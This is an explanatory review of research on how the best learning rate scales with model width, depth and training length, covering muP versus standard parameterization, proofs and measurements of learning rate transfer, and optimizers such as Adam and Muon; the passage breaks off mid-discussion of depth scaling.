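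For NTK, even this conclusion is doubtful. When Everett and colleagues scaled Adam's ε with the expected size of each layer's gradients, the NTK losses were 2.576 with full-alignment rates and 2.577 with no-alignment rates. The μP losses still differed, at 2.601 and 2.590 respectively. This gap of about 0.01 is small but probably more than noise, since they treated losses within 0.1 percent of each other, about 0.003, as equal when tuning the constants.

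Adjusting ε helped the mean-field parameterization most, reducing its losses to 2.590 and 2.583. This supports the view that ε was the main cause of its poor results. In exact arithmetic, SP with suitable learning rates is equivalent to NTK, and μP is equivalent to mean-field. After the adjustment, the losses within each pair became similar.

#### When updates scale with the weights

The theory did worse for Adam with parameter scaling, which behaves much like Adafactor. The prescribed learning rate exponent is −1/2 for the hidden layers under full alignment and 0 for every layer under no alignment. Switching between the two rules should shift the leftover exponent by about 1/2, as it did for ordinary Adam, but the leftover exponents were between −0.29 and 0.05 under both rules.

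Here the no-alignment rates gave clearly lower losses than the full-alignment rates. With SP, the gap grew with model size, reaching 2.577 versus 2.675 in the largest model. The lowest loss among the 26.8-billion-parameter models, 2.554, came from NTK with parameter scaling, no-alignment rates and the adjusted ε.

The embeddings may have determined the best base learning rate in these runs, since both rules keep the embeddings' exponent at 0. If so, the full-alignment rules would make the hidden layers of wide models learn more slowly than necessary. This would explain both the similar leftover exponents and the worsening loss, but Everett and colleagues did not test it and left the cause open.

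### Standard initial weights with μP learning rates

The best recipe for ordinary Adam in the Everett study combines standard initial weights with μP's learning rates. It differs from μP only in the initial readout weights, which have size 1/√n instead of 1/n. A 15.3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a loss of 2.594, slightly lower than the 2.599 of the μP model with 26.8 billion parameters.

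Everett and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons favoured μP because they gave μP, but not SP, separate learning rates and tuned constants. They conclude that μP's small initial readout weights harm performance. This conclusion fits their view that changes in the last hidden activations align only weakly with the initial readout weights.

In Haas and colleagues' language models, the logits did not grow as μP's theory predicts. They attribute this to the large vocabulary, not to weak alignment. By standard estimates for random matrices, a random readout matrix for a vocabulary of V tokens can make typical output entries at most about 1 + √(n/V) times as large as typical input entries, where n is the width. This factor grows like √n only when n is much larger than V.

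| Task | Answers V | Width range | Growth in the maximum factor | Growth if proportional to √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models of Everett and colleagues | about 32,000 | 128 to 16,384 | 1.6-fold | 11-fold |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 256 to 4,096 | 3.5-fold | 4-fold |

In a language model of practical width, standard initial readout weights cause little extra logit growth even if the activations align with them perfectly. Everett and colleagues' recipe may therefore work well for a different reason from the one they gave, and its benefit may not last once the width is much larger than the vocabulary.

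Haas and colleagues tested the recipe in both situations. In their GPT models, whose vocabulary was much larger than their width, the best learning rate was about the same at every width. The final loss was similar to SP's with a single learning rate, but they had not tuned the constants that helped Everett and colleagues. In their image classifiers, which were much wider than the number of classes, the best learning rate after one pass fell with width, often with an exponent near −1/2, but the largest stable rate did not fall.

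Under cross-entropy, logit growth can make learning worse without lowering the largest stable learning rate, so that rate no longer predicts the best one here. Multiplying all the learning rates by a further 1/√n would keep the logits bounded but weaken feature learning. Many of the measured optima were close to this scaling.

This explanation is incomplete, because deep MLPs trained by SGD with a single learning rate also have logits that grow like √n at the stability limit, yet their best learning rate stays close to that limit. Haas and colleagues considered whether the readout's updates were the cause. With standard initial weights, changes in the hidden layers move the logits in proportion to √n, while the readout's updates move them by a constant amount, so the readout's updates have a vanishing influence on the probabilities as width grows. They increased the readout's learning rate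 by a factor of √n to correct this imbalance. Under Adam, this made the best learning rate somewhat more consistent across widths on CIFAR-10. Under SGD, the best rate after one pass still fell with width on the image tasks and the synthetic task, so the imbalance cannot be the whole cause.

In image classifiers trained for 20 passes over the data, a badly chosen learning rate also did much less harm with the recipe's standard initial readout weights than with μP's.

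### Independent fits from 2026

Other researchers have fitted learning rates directly, without assuming any infinite-width theory. Zhou and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feedforward networks. The models had 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and one AdamW learning rate applied to all weights. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the best rate was

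38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35).

The exponent of −0.22 is for the parameter count, not the width. Zhou and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth constant, so the parameter count grew roughly as the cube of the width. The exponent for width and depth growing together is therefore about −0.67, close to the −0.65 from the GPT-3 learning rates. Because depth changed too, this result does not test the predictions for width alone. Most initial weights also had a standard deviation of 0.02 at every size, whereas SP would make the hidden weights smaller in wider models.

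Their search for better rates for individual parts of the network bears more directly on the idea of a compromise. They varied the rates of the embeddings, hidden layers, readout and router one at a time, and found optima close to the best single rate. In a model of 4 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens, separate rates changed the loss by no more than 0.01 in the later part of training. By comparison, separate rates and tuned constants lowered the loss of Everett and colleagues' dense 4-billion-parameter SP model by 0.028. Using a single rate seems to raise the loss only slightly in some modern architectures, perhaps because normalization makes them less sensitive to badly scaled updates.

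The dependence on D also means that an exponent measured at one training length may not apply at another. Everett and colleagues repeated their single-rate fits with 20 training tokens per non-embedding parameter, so wider models trained for longer. The exponents were lower than in the 50,000-step runs for all twelve combinations of optimizer and parameterization, by a median of 0.46. For SP, the exponent fell from −0.95 to −1.18 under Adam and from −0.38 to −1.27 under SGD.

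Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, question whether the best learning rate follows a power law at all. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models at widths from 256 to 2,048, on 5 to 100 billion tokens. They varied one AdamW learning rate for all weights except the embeddings, whose rate they kept fixed. On logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, the best learning rate curved upward for larger models and longer runs, so a line fitted to small runs predicted rates that were too low for large ones.

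Their explanation concerns the effective learning rate, which is how far the direction of the weights moves in one step. This is nearly the same as the relative update that Kosson and colleagues studied. The effective learning rate is proportional to the learning rate at first, and to its square root once weight decay has brought the weights to equilibrium. Halving the effective learning rate therefore requires a 2-fold reduction in the learning rate before equilibrium but a 4-fold reduction at equilibrium.

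Training also takes longer to reach equilibrium at low learning rates. With a rate of 2^(−16) and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the characteristic time is 327,680 steps, while the longest run was about 200,000. As models and datasets grow, the best learning rate falls and training spends more time out of equilibrium, so the exponent moves closer to zero. When Yang and colleagues plotted the best effective rate instead, the curve was much straighter. They also trained a 64-million-parameter model with AdamH, an optimizer that sets the effective rate directly, and its best rate followed a nearly perfect power law in the amount of data.

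### Are the predictions best for Transformers?

Haas and colleagues suggest that width-scaling predictions are even more accurate for deep and sensitive architectures such as Transformers. They argue that a network with many hidden layers recovers less easily from oversized updates, so the stability limit constrains it more tightly.

The evidence that depth improves agreement with the theory comes mainly from MLPs, where eight- and ten-layer networks matched the predicted limit better than shallow ones. Haas and colleagues did not vary the depth of their Transformers. Their Transformer results with SGD fit their claim, but those with AdamW and trainable LayerNorm parameters do not, because the largest stable learning rate had an exponent of about −1/2 instead of −1. The best learning rates for deep MLPs under Adam did follow the predicted −1. Freezing the LayerNorm parameters made the Transformers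 match the prediction, which supports the explanation of the discrepancy, but few engineers train Transformers that way.

The theory also predicts only an upper limit on the learning rate, and Everett and colleagues caution that the best learning rate may have a different exponent. The two exponents clearly differ for the image classifiers with μP learning rates.

Exponents of −1/2 and −1 are easier to tell apart in measurements than values between them. Over a 16-fold range of widths, these two exponents lead to learning rates that differ by a factor of 4. Exponents of −0.5 and −0.65 lead to a difference of only a factor of 1.5, which a coarse grid can miss. Haas and colleagues also ran each AdamW configuration with a single random seed. Everett and colleagues' fits are more precise because their widths span a factor of 128, so misjudging the best rate at one end by a factor of √2 changes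 the exponent estimated from the end points by only 0.07. Yang and colleagues tried learning rates in steps of a factor of 2 over an 8-fold range of widths, where an error of one step would change that estimate by 1/3. They reduced this error by fitting a smooth curve to the losses.

The loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so the best learning rate is hard to locate, but small errors in it raise the loss only slightly. Yang and colleagues extrapolated from smaller models to predict the best rate for a model of 707 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, using about a fifth of the compute of the full run. The predicted rate was too low, but it raised the loss by only 0.003. Making up that difference would have taken about 8 percent more training.

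## Why does a learning rate tuned on a narrow model work on a wide one?

Training a very large model dozens of times to find its best learning rate is usually too expensive. Learning rate transfer avoids this by tuning a narrow model, adjusting the result for width by a fixed rule, and using it on the wide model. Yang, Hu and colleagues introduced this method as μTransfer in *Tensor Programs V*. Both models follow μP, which specifies how hyperparameters such as the learning rate scale with powers of the width. Only the constants multiplying those powers need tuning, and the wide model reuses the narrow model's constants.

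Their best-known test, in 2022, used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They searched for good settings on a model with 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then copied them to the large model. It outperformed the published results for GPT-3 at that size, and the search used 7 percent as much compute as the final training run. Other groups have since had mixed results with μP on language models and image generators, as Hayou notes in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2026).

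μP keeps the size of each layer's updates independent of width, but this alone does not guarantee that the best learning rate is independent of width too. For years the evidence that it is came almost entirely from experiments.

### Proving that the best learning rate converges

Hayou gave the first proof of learning rate transfer across widths for networks of any depth, but only for linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear function in between. In the proof's setting, gradient descent on squared loss updates the L hidden matrices using all the data at every step, while the input and readout weights keep their starting values.

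After one step with learning rate η, each hidden matrix equals its starting value plus η times a correction. The output contains the product of all L matrices, so it is a polynomial in η:

f = f₀ + φ₁η + φ₂η² + … + φ_L η^L.

The coefficient φ₁ collects the effects of changing one matrix at a time, φ₂ the effects of changing two together, and so on. Under μP, the starting output f₀ vanishes as the width n grows. For k of 2 or more, φₖ shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(k−1)/2), while φ₁ approaches a fixed number. In the limit the output is therefore a linear function of η, and the loss is a parabola with its minimum at

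η = (m/L) × yᵀKy / ‖Ky‖².

Here m is the number of training examples, y lists their targets, and K contains the inner products between inputs, divided by the input dimension. If there is one example, with K = 1 and a target of 1, each matrix adds η to the output. A network with four hidden matrices outputs 4η, so its best learning rate is 0.25. At finite width the best rate differs from this limit by an amount of order 1/√n, so the best rate for a network 100 times as wide is about 10 times closer to the limit.

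Later steps are harder to analyze because the gradients depend on η. After two steps the polynomial can have degree 2L(L + 1), which is 40 for four matrices, and some of the higher-power terms do not vanish at infinite width. Hayou therefore uses a less explicit argument for any fixed number of steps. Yang and Hu's theorems imply that all the coefficients converge as width grows, so the loss curve does too. The limiting curve slopes downward at η = 0 and rises without bound for large η, so its minimum is at a nonzero, finite η. If only one η minimizes the curve, the best learning rates of the finite networks converge to it. Unlike the one-step result, this argument gives no rate of convergence.

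The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear networks or Adam, but in Hayou's experiments the best learning rate also stabilized as width increased in ReLU networks trained with Adam for 20 steps.

#### What goes wrong in other parameterizations

Hayou proves that under the standard parameterization (SP), with no width factor in the learning rate, the best learning rate for one step goes to zero as the width n grows. SP starts with larger readout weights than μP, so a step with the same learning rate changes the output n times as much. The best rate should then fall roughly as 1/n, which is close to what Hayou measured.

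This drift is not a decisive argument for μP, because an engineer could divide SP's learning rate by n. In the one-example problem, the best constant would then also converge, even though the network would be in the kernel regime.

Hayou also states, with only a brief argument, that the best learning rate under the NTK parameterization grows without bound as width increases. This is hard to reconcile with the kernel calculation, in which the tangent kernel does not depend on width. A fixed learning rate therefore changes the output by a similar amount at every width, and the best rate for a single training example stays constant. With several examples, the best rate depends on the network's starting outputs, which remain random in the infinite-width limit. It therefore does not converge to one predictable number, which Hayou's definition of transfer requires, but it does not diverge either.

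### Why convergence is not enough

If the best learning rate still changes a lot between widths 256 and 4,096, it is little help to know that it would settle down at a width of a billion. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, measure the speed of convergence with three quantities:

- The loss gap, a, is the difference between the best loss at width n and the best loss at infinite width.
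- The hyperparameter gap, b, is the distance between the best settings at those two widths.
- The transfer gap, c, is the extra loss of an infinitely wide network that uses the best settings for width n.

Near its minimum, a smooth loss curve is approximately a parabola, so an error of b in the setting raises the loss by an amount of order b². This increase is the transfer gap, c. The loss gap, a, limits b, which is the distance between the two minima. If two curves differ by at most a and one of them is a parabola, their minima are at most a constant times √a apart. So b² is at most of order a, and the transfer gap shrinks at least as fast as the loss gap.

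Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if b shrinks faster than √a, which makes c negligible compared with a. A learning rate tuned on a narrow model may then be almost exactly right for a wide one, even if the narrow model has a much higher loss.

Suppose the infinite-width loss rises by 0.05b² when the learning rate is b doublings away from its best value. Let the loss gap be 0.32 at width 256 and shrink like n^(−1/2). At width 256 the best learning rate is one doubling away from its limit. The following table compares two speeds of convergence:

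| | Width 256 | Width 4,096, b ∝ n^(−1/2) | Width 4,096, b ∝ n^(−1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gap a | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Hyperparameter gap b, in doublings | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Transfer gap c | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.0125 |
| c as a share of a | 16% | 4% | 16% |

When b shrinks like n^(−1/2), transfer is fast. When it shrinks like n^(−1/4), the best learning rate still converges, but the extra loss from using the wrong one remains the same share of the loss gap.

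Ghosh and colleagues also prove that transfer saves computation in the long run if and only if the transfer is fast. They compare a grid search at the final model's width with one that uses the same total compute to search at a smaller width and then train a single wide model. Suppose a training run takes compute proportional to n², there are four settings to tune, and both a and b shrink like n^(−1/2). Using 10,000 times as much compute then reduces the remaining loss gap 10-fold with transfer, but only 4.6-fold with direct tuning. If b shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead, both methods reduce the gap 4.6-fold.

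The proof assumes that the infinite-width loss curve has a definite minimum, not a flat valley, and that changing the width shifts the loss by a similar amount for all nearly optimal settings.

### μP networks in which transfer is slow

Ghosh and colleagues proved fast transfer for one simple model, which has a random, fixed hidden layer and a trained readout. The tuned setting is the penalty on large readout weights. Both a and b shrink like 1/n relative to the input dimension, so c shrinks like 1/n².

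μP does not guarantee the same for networks that learn features. In one experiment, Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to decide whether a random point in 64 dimensions lay inside or outside a ball. The best Adam learning rate appeared to have a limit, but it was still drifting upward as the networks widened. Its distance from the estimated limit shrank only about as fast as √a, so transfer offered no advantage over direct tuning. They suspect that this is because a two-layer network needs enormous width to represent a ball accurately.

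In another experiment, networks that again followed μP were trained on a target proportional to the length of the vector formed by the first 15 coordinates of a 64-dimensional input. As the width grew, the best learning rate steadily approached about 0.1, then jumped at width 8,192. An engineer who had tuned several narrower models would have seen a convincing trend and chosen a learning rate clearly worse than the best one for the wide model.

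In this problem, the plot of loss against learning rate had two minima. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the network can lower its loss in two ways, which favour different learning rates. Training the input layer can turn each neuron towards a useful direction and change its strength, whereas training the readout can only change its strength. If one mechanism overtakes the other at some width, the best learning rate jumps from one minimum to the other. Dividing the readout's learning rate by 50 at every width left roughly one minimum, made transfer more stable and lowered the loss. This change kept μP's powers of n the same, so the problem was apparently a badly chosen constant whose effect only became visible in wide networks.

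### A part of training that hardly depends on width

Learning rates transferred much better in language models. Ghosh and colleagues trained four-block Llama-style Transformers in μP with Adam, at widths from 128 to 2,048, for one pass through Wikitext-103. The gap between the loss and its estimated limit shrank slowly with width n, as n^(−0.52), yet the learning rate tuned at width 128 was essentially optimal at width 2,048.

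One proposed explanation is that a few directions in weight space provide most of the loss reduction and determine the best learning rate. Training along these directions is nearly the same at every width, so the best learning rate changes little with width. Wider networks do better because of many weaker directions, whose contribution depends less on the learning rate.

To look for such a split, they averaged the weights over recent steps to remove oscillations. Along this smoothed path, the change in loss at each step is close to the sum over all weights of gradient times weight change. For a weight matrix with gradient G and update ΔW, this sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues of

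½ (GᵀΔW + ΔWᵀG),

and each eigenvalue is the contribution of one direction. If the eigenvalues are −0.05, −0.03, −0.01 and −0.01, the step lowers the loss by 0.10, and the two strongest directions account for 0.08 of it.

In the Llama-style models, the 60 strongest directions in each matrix accounted for most of the total reduction, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models, especially late in training. Near the best learning rate, their contribution also varied less with the rate, so it did not move the overall minimum much.

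This evidence is partly circular because, when comparing learning rates, Ghosh and colleagues chose the number of strong directions to keep differences between widths small and the minimum close to that of the total loss. The results therefore show that a suitable split exists, but not that the strong directions cause learning rates to transfer. Ghosh and colleagues call their evidence qualitative.

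#### Adam and Muon

Results with Muon, a recent optimizer for hidden matrices, give the idea some independent support. Muon makes each update about equally strong in all directions, whereas a few directions dominate Adam's updates. When Muon trained the same Transformers, only about the 10 strongest directions contributed stably across widths. The best learning rate also shifted more than under Adam, and the rate tuned at width 128 was a noticeably poor choice for the widest models. Muon still performed better than Adam overall, so its imperfect transfer was not a reason to avoid it.

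Dion, a related optimizer, can limit the number of directions in each update. Transfer became nearly perfect when Ghosh and colleagues capped this number at 128, but the best learning rate drifted as it had under Muon when they let the number grow to half the width. Even with the cap, the contribution of the strong directions varied more across widths than under Adam, so good transfer does not seem to require the exact pattern they had proposed.

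The contrast was also weaker in GPT-2-style models trained on a billion tokens of web text. Muon's best learning rate still varied with width, but the loss changed so little near the best rate that using the one from width 128 in wider models barely increased the loss.

#### Easy and hard examples

Whether a learning rate transfers can depend on which examples are used to measure the loss. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer MLPs on CIFAR-10 and ranked the test images by how much their loss depended on the weaker directions. For the 25 percent of images that depended on them least, mostly simple pictures, the best learning rate was nearly the same at every width. For the 5 percent that depended on them most, the best learning rate fell clearly as width increased. A learning rate tuned on a small model's average loss may therefore be a poor choice if the final model's users care mainly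 about difficult cases.

### Transfer when training gets longer

*Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) shows that concentration of the loss reduction in a few directions cannot by itself explain fast transfer. The paper studies a linear network under μP with only one trainable matrix. Each gradient of that matrix has a single direction, which therefore accounts for all of the first-order loss reduction. Even so, transfer is fast for some datasets and not for others.

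Their main result allows the number of training steps, T, to grow with the width. At infinite width, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of the input matrix K by 1 − ηλ/m, where λ is the eigenvalue and m the number of examples. In their numerical example, m is 4 and the eigenvalues are 7, 4, 2 and 1. A learning rate of 1 gives multipliers of −0.75, 0, 0.5 and 0.75. A higher rate would make the error along the first eigenvector shrink more slowly, and a lower rate would do the same to the last. In a long run the slowest errors dominate, so the best learning rate balances the two extremes:

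η = 2m / (λ_max + λ_min) = 8/8 = 1.

The largest stable rate, by contrast, is 2m/λ_max, or about 1.14, and depends only on the largest eigenvalue. A popular explanation of transfer draws on a 2024 finding by Lorenzo Noci and colleagues that the largest curvature of the loss hardly changes with width under μP. In this example, that would fix the largest stable rate but not the best rate.

At width n, the eigenvalues differ from their infinite-width values by about 1/√n, and the best learning rate shifts by a similar amount. Sakai and Imaizumi prove that after T steps the ratio of the transfer gap to the loss gap is of order T/√n, so transfer is fast if T grows more slowly than √n. The proof requires the largest and smallest positive eigenvalues to be distinct and to matter for the targets.

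This result extends Hayou's setting, in which the number of training steps T stays fixed, but it does not cover ordinary training runs. At width 4,096 the square root of the width is 64, while language models train for many thousands of steps. The learning rate may still transfer well in longer runs, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The simulations with growing T used widths up to about a million, but T never exceeded 16.

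Transfer is not fast in this model if all the positive eigenvalues are equal. In that case, one learning rate removes all the error at infinite width, and both the loss gap and the transfer gap shrink like n^(−T), where n is the width and T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, ten steps at width 100 would leave gaps of 10^(−20). Transfer fails here under Ghosh and colleagues' definition, which compares the two gaps and ignores their absolute size, but the failure has almost no practical effect because both gaps are so small.

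### Which part of μP makes the difference?

These theories treat μP as a single recipe, although it differs from SP in several ways. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Dayal Kalra and Maissam Barkeshli tested every combination of these differences. They trained 12-block GPT-style Transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048, using AdamW on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. In one set of runs, models of every width trained for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. In a second set, larger models trained for longer. For each of the 16 combinations, they tried 20 learning rates and eight strengths of weight decay at eight widths.

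Their version of SP already divides every learning rate by the width n, and they plot and compare only the constant that remains. So when they report that SP's best learning rate converges, they mean that the actual rate falls like 1/n in wide models. By their rule, copying the actual learning rate from width 128 to width 2,048 would make it 16 times too large.

#### Three measures of transfer

A stable best learning rate is of little use if training at that rate is erratic or gives a poor model. Kalra and Barkeshli therefore fit one formula to the losses from all widths and learning rates:

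L = L∞ + A n^(−α) + ½ C n^γ (ν − ν∞ − B n^(−β))².

Here ν is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate constant. L∞ is the loss at infinite width, and ν∞ is the best ν there. The exponents α and β describe how fast the loss and the best learning rate converge, and γ describes how the valley around the best rate narrows or widens. They derive three measures from such fits:

- The predictability error is the mean squared difference between the formula and the measured losses. Erratic training makes it large.
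- The robustness exponent is κ = α − 2β + γ. If it is negative, errors in the learning rate matter less and less in wide models, relative to the remaining loss gap.
- The asymptotic loss degradation is the difference between L∞ and the lowest L∞ of any combination tested.

If the valley keeps its shape, then γ is zero and κ is negative exactly when β > α/2, which is Ghosh and colleagues' condition for fast transfer. In the earlier numerical example, κ is −0.5 when b shrinks like n^(−1/2) and 0 when b shrinks like n^(−1/4).

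In the fixed-length runs, μP and SP were surprisingly similar on two of the three measures. Both had strongly negative κ (−2.6 for μP and −3.5 for SP), and SP's limiting loss was only slightly worse. But SP's predictability error was about three times as large as μP's, because training was unstable near the best learning rate. SP's lower κ does not mean that it transfers better, because the data cannot determine β when the best rate barely changes with width. In that case, Kalra and Barkeshli assume rapid convergence and cap the exponent at 2.

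#### The embedding learning rate

The table lists the four differences and what happened when Kalra and Barkeshli changed them one at a time. The size of an attention head is d.

| Difference | SP | μP | Effect of using μP's rule in SP | Effect of using SP's rule in μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 1/n | constant | removed the instability; matched μP on all three measures | brought the instability back |
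| LayerNorm learning rate | 1/n | constant | predictability error about 10 times larger | almost none |
| Variance of starting readout weights | 1/n | 1/n² | almost none | instability at small widths |
| Divisor of attention scores | √d | d | κ rose to 0.5 | κ rose to 0.9 |

The embedding learning rate thus accounts for most of μP's advantage in these runs. Under Adam, embeddings need a learning rate that does not change with width, but SP makes it 16 times smaller when the width grows from 128 to 2,048.

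It is easy to see why slow embeddings would raise the loss, but not why they would make training unstable. In another experiment, Kalra and Barkeshli started runs in SP and switched only the embeddings to μP's faster rate partway through. An early switch removed the instability and lowered the loss, although the rule for the hidden layers stayed the same. This is evidence against the idea that the instability arises only because engineers raise the shared learning rate to help the embeddings and thereby push the hidden layers too far. Kalra and Barkeshli leave the cause open. In the opposite experiment, slowing the embeddings of a μP model caused a lasting increase in loss of 0.1 to 0.2, which was larger for earlier switches.

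The result extends beyond token embeddings. In convolutional networks trained with Adam on CIFAR-100, the best learning rate constant under SP rose with width. Giving the first layer μP's learning rate removed most of this drift, while changing the initial readout weights had little effect.

The starting readout weights had little effect in the Transformers, which fits the earlier calculation for large vocabularies. These models had a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and a width of at most 2,048, so SP's readout should have caused little extra logit growth. Kalra and Barkeshli instead suggest that learning rate warmup moves the network away from the sharply curved region where large readout weights place it. Warmup did matter for μP, where the loss curves were too noisy for reliable transfer when warmup lasted only 1 to 5 percent of training, and became noticeably smoother at 10 percent.

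The attention result should be interpreted differently because every model had heads of size 64. Dividing by 64 instead of 8 makes the attention scores eight times smaller at every width, so the comparison changes a constant, not a scaling exponent. As in Ghosh and colleagues' two-valley problem, a constant that seems irrelevant to the theory can determine whether a learning rate transfers.

Weight decay made the losses more predictable but raised the limiting loss in these fixed-length runs. Some combinations transferred reliably without it, so weight decay cannot explain every case of transfer.

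#### Two different results for LayerNorm

Training the LayerNorm parameters more slowly in μP had almost no effect in Kalra and Barkeshli's runs, but Haas and colleagues found that freezing them in SP moved the best learning rate's exponent with width from about −1/2 towards −1.

The two experiments tested different things. Haas and colleagues used one learning rate for all weights, so the LayerNorm parameters could influence the best compromise between layers. In μP, the embeddings and hidden layers already have suitable rates, and slowing the LayerNorm parameters creates no conflict between them. Slowly trained parameters can also still adapt over 10,000 steps, unlike frozen ones.

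The results for SP itself still disagree, even though the LayerNorm parameters were trainable in both studies. If the exponent were −1/2, the constant that Kalra and Barkeshli plot would have quadrupled between widths 128 and 2,048. They report that it converged instead, which implies an exponent near −1, as Everett and colleagues also found. This adds to the doubt that trainable LayerNorm parameters alone produce the exponent of −1/2.

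## What happens to the predictions when depth, data or experts grow along with width?

Most of the tests so far increased only a model's width. Companies that build large language models also add layers, train on more data and divide layers into experts, often all at once.

The predicted exponent can depend on which quantities grow together. Suppose again that each training step moves some quantity a further 1/n from its infinite-width value, where n is the width. After 100 steps, the total error is 0.1 at width 1,000 and 0.025 at width 4,000, so the exponent is −1. Now let the number of steps grow like n². The wider network takes 1,600 steps and its error is 0.4, so the exponent is +1, even though each step still adds an error of 1/n. Taking width to infinity first misses this growth, because the error per step is already zero before the number of steps increases.

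A prediction can therefore fail either because the finite network is too far from its limit or because theorists took a limit that doesn't match how the model grows.

### Longer training

A common rule for compute-efficient training is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. If a model grows only in width n, its parameter count grows roughly as n². Under this rule, the number of training tokens grows at the same rate, as does the number of steps if the batch size is fixed. A model 16 times as wide therefore trains for about 256 times as many steps.

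In the worst case, the effects of all these steps add up fully, and the learning rate needs an extra factor of 1/n². Everett and colleagues consider such rates far too low to be useful. In the compute-optimal runs described earlier, the exponent of the best learning rate fell by at most 0.89, and under Adam by no more than 0.29. That 0.29 drop, from −1.09 to −1.38, occurred in μP with one learning rate for all weights. Using the first exponent to extrapolate over a 16-fold range of widths would still give a learning rate 2.2 times too high. Everett and colleagues therefore advise tuning small models at their own compute-optimal training length rather than tuning larger models in short runs.

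Other researchers have measured the effect of data separately. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best learning rate for a 208-million-parameter Transformer, trained on 10 to 166 billion tokens, scaled as the number of tokens to the power −0.32. With 16 times as much data, the best learning rate was therefore 2.4 times lower. Shigida and colleagues found an exponent of about −1/3 in normalized Transformers. They note that an argument based on stochastic differential equations predicts −1/2, a steeper decline than they observed.

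If the number of tokens grows like n², a data exponent of −0.32 adds −0.64 to the width exponent. This is a larger shift than Everett and colleagues saw under Adam. One possible reason is that they used no weight decay, so the weights kept growing and the relative updates shrank without any change in the learning rate.

A power law may also be only a local approximation, because the best learning rates that Yang and colleagues measured curved upward at large scales. So longer training lowers the best learning rate, but by less than small experiments suggest. Their predictions improved when they extrapolated the effective learning rate instead. They used short runs of a 707-million-parameter model to predict the best setting for 100 billion tokens, which took 13 percent of the compute of the full run. The error from extrapolating the ordinary learning rate would have taken 17 percent more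 training to make up, compared with 1.2 percent for the effective learning rate.

Kalra and Barkeshli applied their three measures of transfer to compute-optimal training. Most combinations of μP's and SP's rules reached nearly the same limiting loss, so the choice of parameterization mattered less than in runs of fixed length. Without weight decay, most combinations also had a negative robustness exponent. As weight decay increased, this exponent rose towards zero and transfer became less robust.

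They suggest the cause is that μP assumes a fixed number of steps. Their runs kept the product of learning rate and decay coefficient the same at every width. If that product is 0.0001, AdamW's weights mainly reflect the last 10,000 steps or so at a constant learning rate. This covers all of a 10,000-step run, but a network 16 times as wide would train for 2.56 million steps, and its final weights would mainly reflect the last 0.4 percent of them. Kalra and Barkeshli tried making the product proportional to 1/n². The best learning rate then shifted less with width, but the shape of the loss curve around it still changed.

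The theorems keep the number of training steps fixed as width grows, so they describe the wrong limit when the number of steps grows too. Shigida and colleagues know of no well-tested theory that predicts how the learning rate should change with the number of tokens, and the exponents in use come from measurements.

### More layers

Transformers have residual connections, which means that each block adds its output to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Extensions of μP to depth multiply this output by a factor that shrinks with the number of blocks, L:

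h_(l+1) = h_l + L^(−α) F_l(h_l).

Here h_l is the vector that enters block l, and F_l is the block's computation. The dispute is whether α should be 1/2 or 1.

As with width, the answer depends on which sums have correlated terms. Before training, the blocks' outputs are independent, so 64 unscaled outputs of size 1 add up to about 8. With α = 1/2, each output shrinks to 1/8 and the total is about 1. With α = 1, each shrinks to 1/64 and the total is about 1/8, which is still stable because the original vector remains. Any α below 1/2 makes the total grow with depth.

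Training changes all L blocks in directions that lower the same loss, so their changes add up fully, and each block can contribute only about 1/L for the total not to grow with depth. Each block's output is multiplied by L^(−α), so the weight updates must have size L^(α − 1). Under Adam, this means the learning rate must shrink like 1/√L if α = 1/2 and stay constant if α = 1.

Without any rule for depth, the best learning rate changes with depth. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, it fell from 0.016 for a model with 8 blocks to 0.008 for one with 24. Unscaled starting outputs make the vector grow like √L, while aligned updates grow like L, so the relative change grows like √L. As a rough estimate, cancelling this growth requires dividing the learning rate by √3, which gives about 0.009. That differs from the measured 0.008 by less than the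 0.002 step between the rates tested. With α = 1/2 and the matching learning rate rule, the best rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016.

The rule did not improve the best loss at any depth, but it removed the need to retune. Width was always 128 times the depth in these experiments, so they do not isolate the effect of depth. They also used MuonH, a variant of Muon that holds each weight matrix at its starting size and is meant to make the best learning rate independent of width.

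#### The case for 1/2

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) classified the combinations of α and update size in *Tensor Programs VI* by taking the width to infinity first and then the depth. Their positive result is for blocks with a single weight matrix. If α is above 1/2, the total contribution of the random starting weights vanishes in deep networks. The vector then changes so smoothly from block to block that neighbouring layers compute nearly the same thing, which Yang, Yu and colleagues call a lack of feature diversity. Only α = 1/2 combines diversity with the largest stable updates. They named this rule Depth-μP and used it to train networks with thousands of blocks, in which good settings transferred across depth.

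A Transformer block, however, applies several matrices in a row. For such blocks, they found that the best settings shifted with depth, both in simple networks and in a Transformer trained on web text. They concluded that every rule of this type is fundamentally limited when blocks have two or more layers.

#### The case for 1

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Don't be lazy*. If a block multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, both equal to 1, and training adds Δ to each, their product changes by 2Δ + Δ². A linear approximation in the weights predicts the 2Δ term, while the Δ² term arises only because both weights change.

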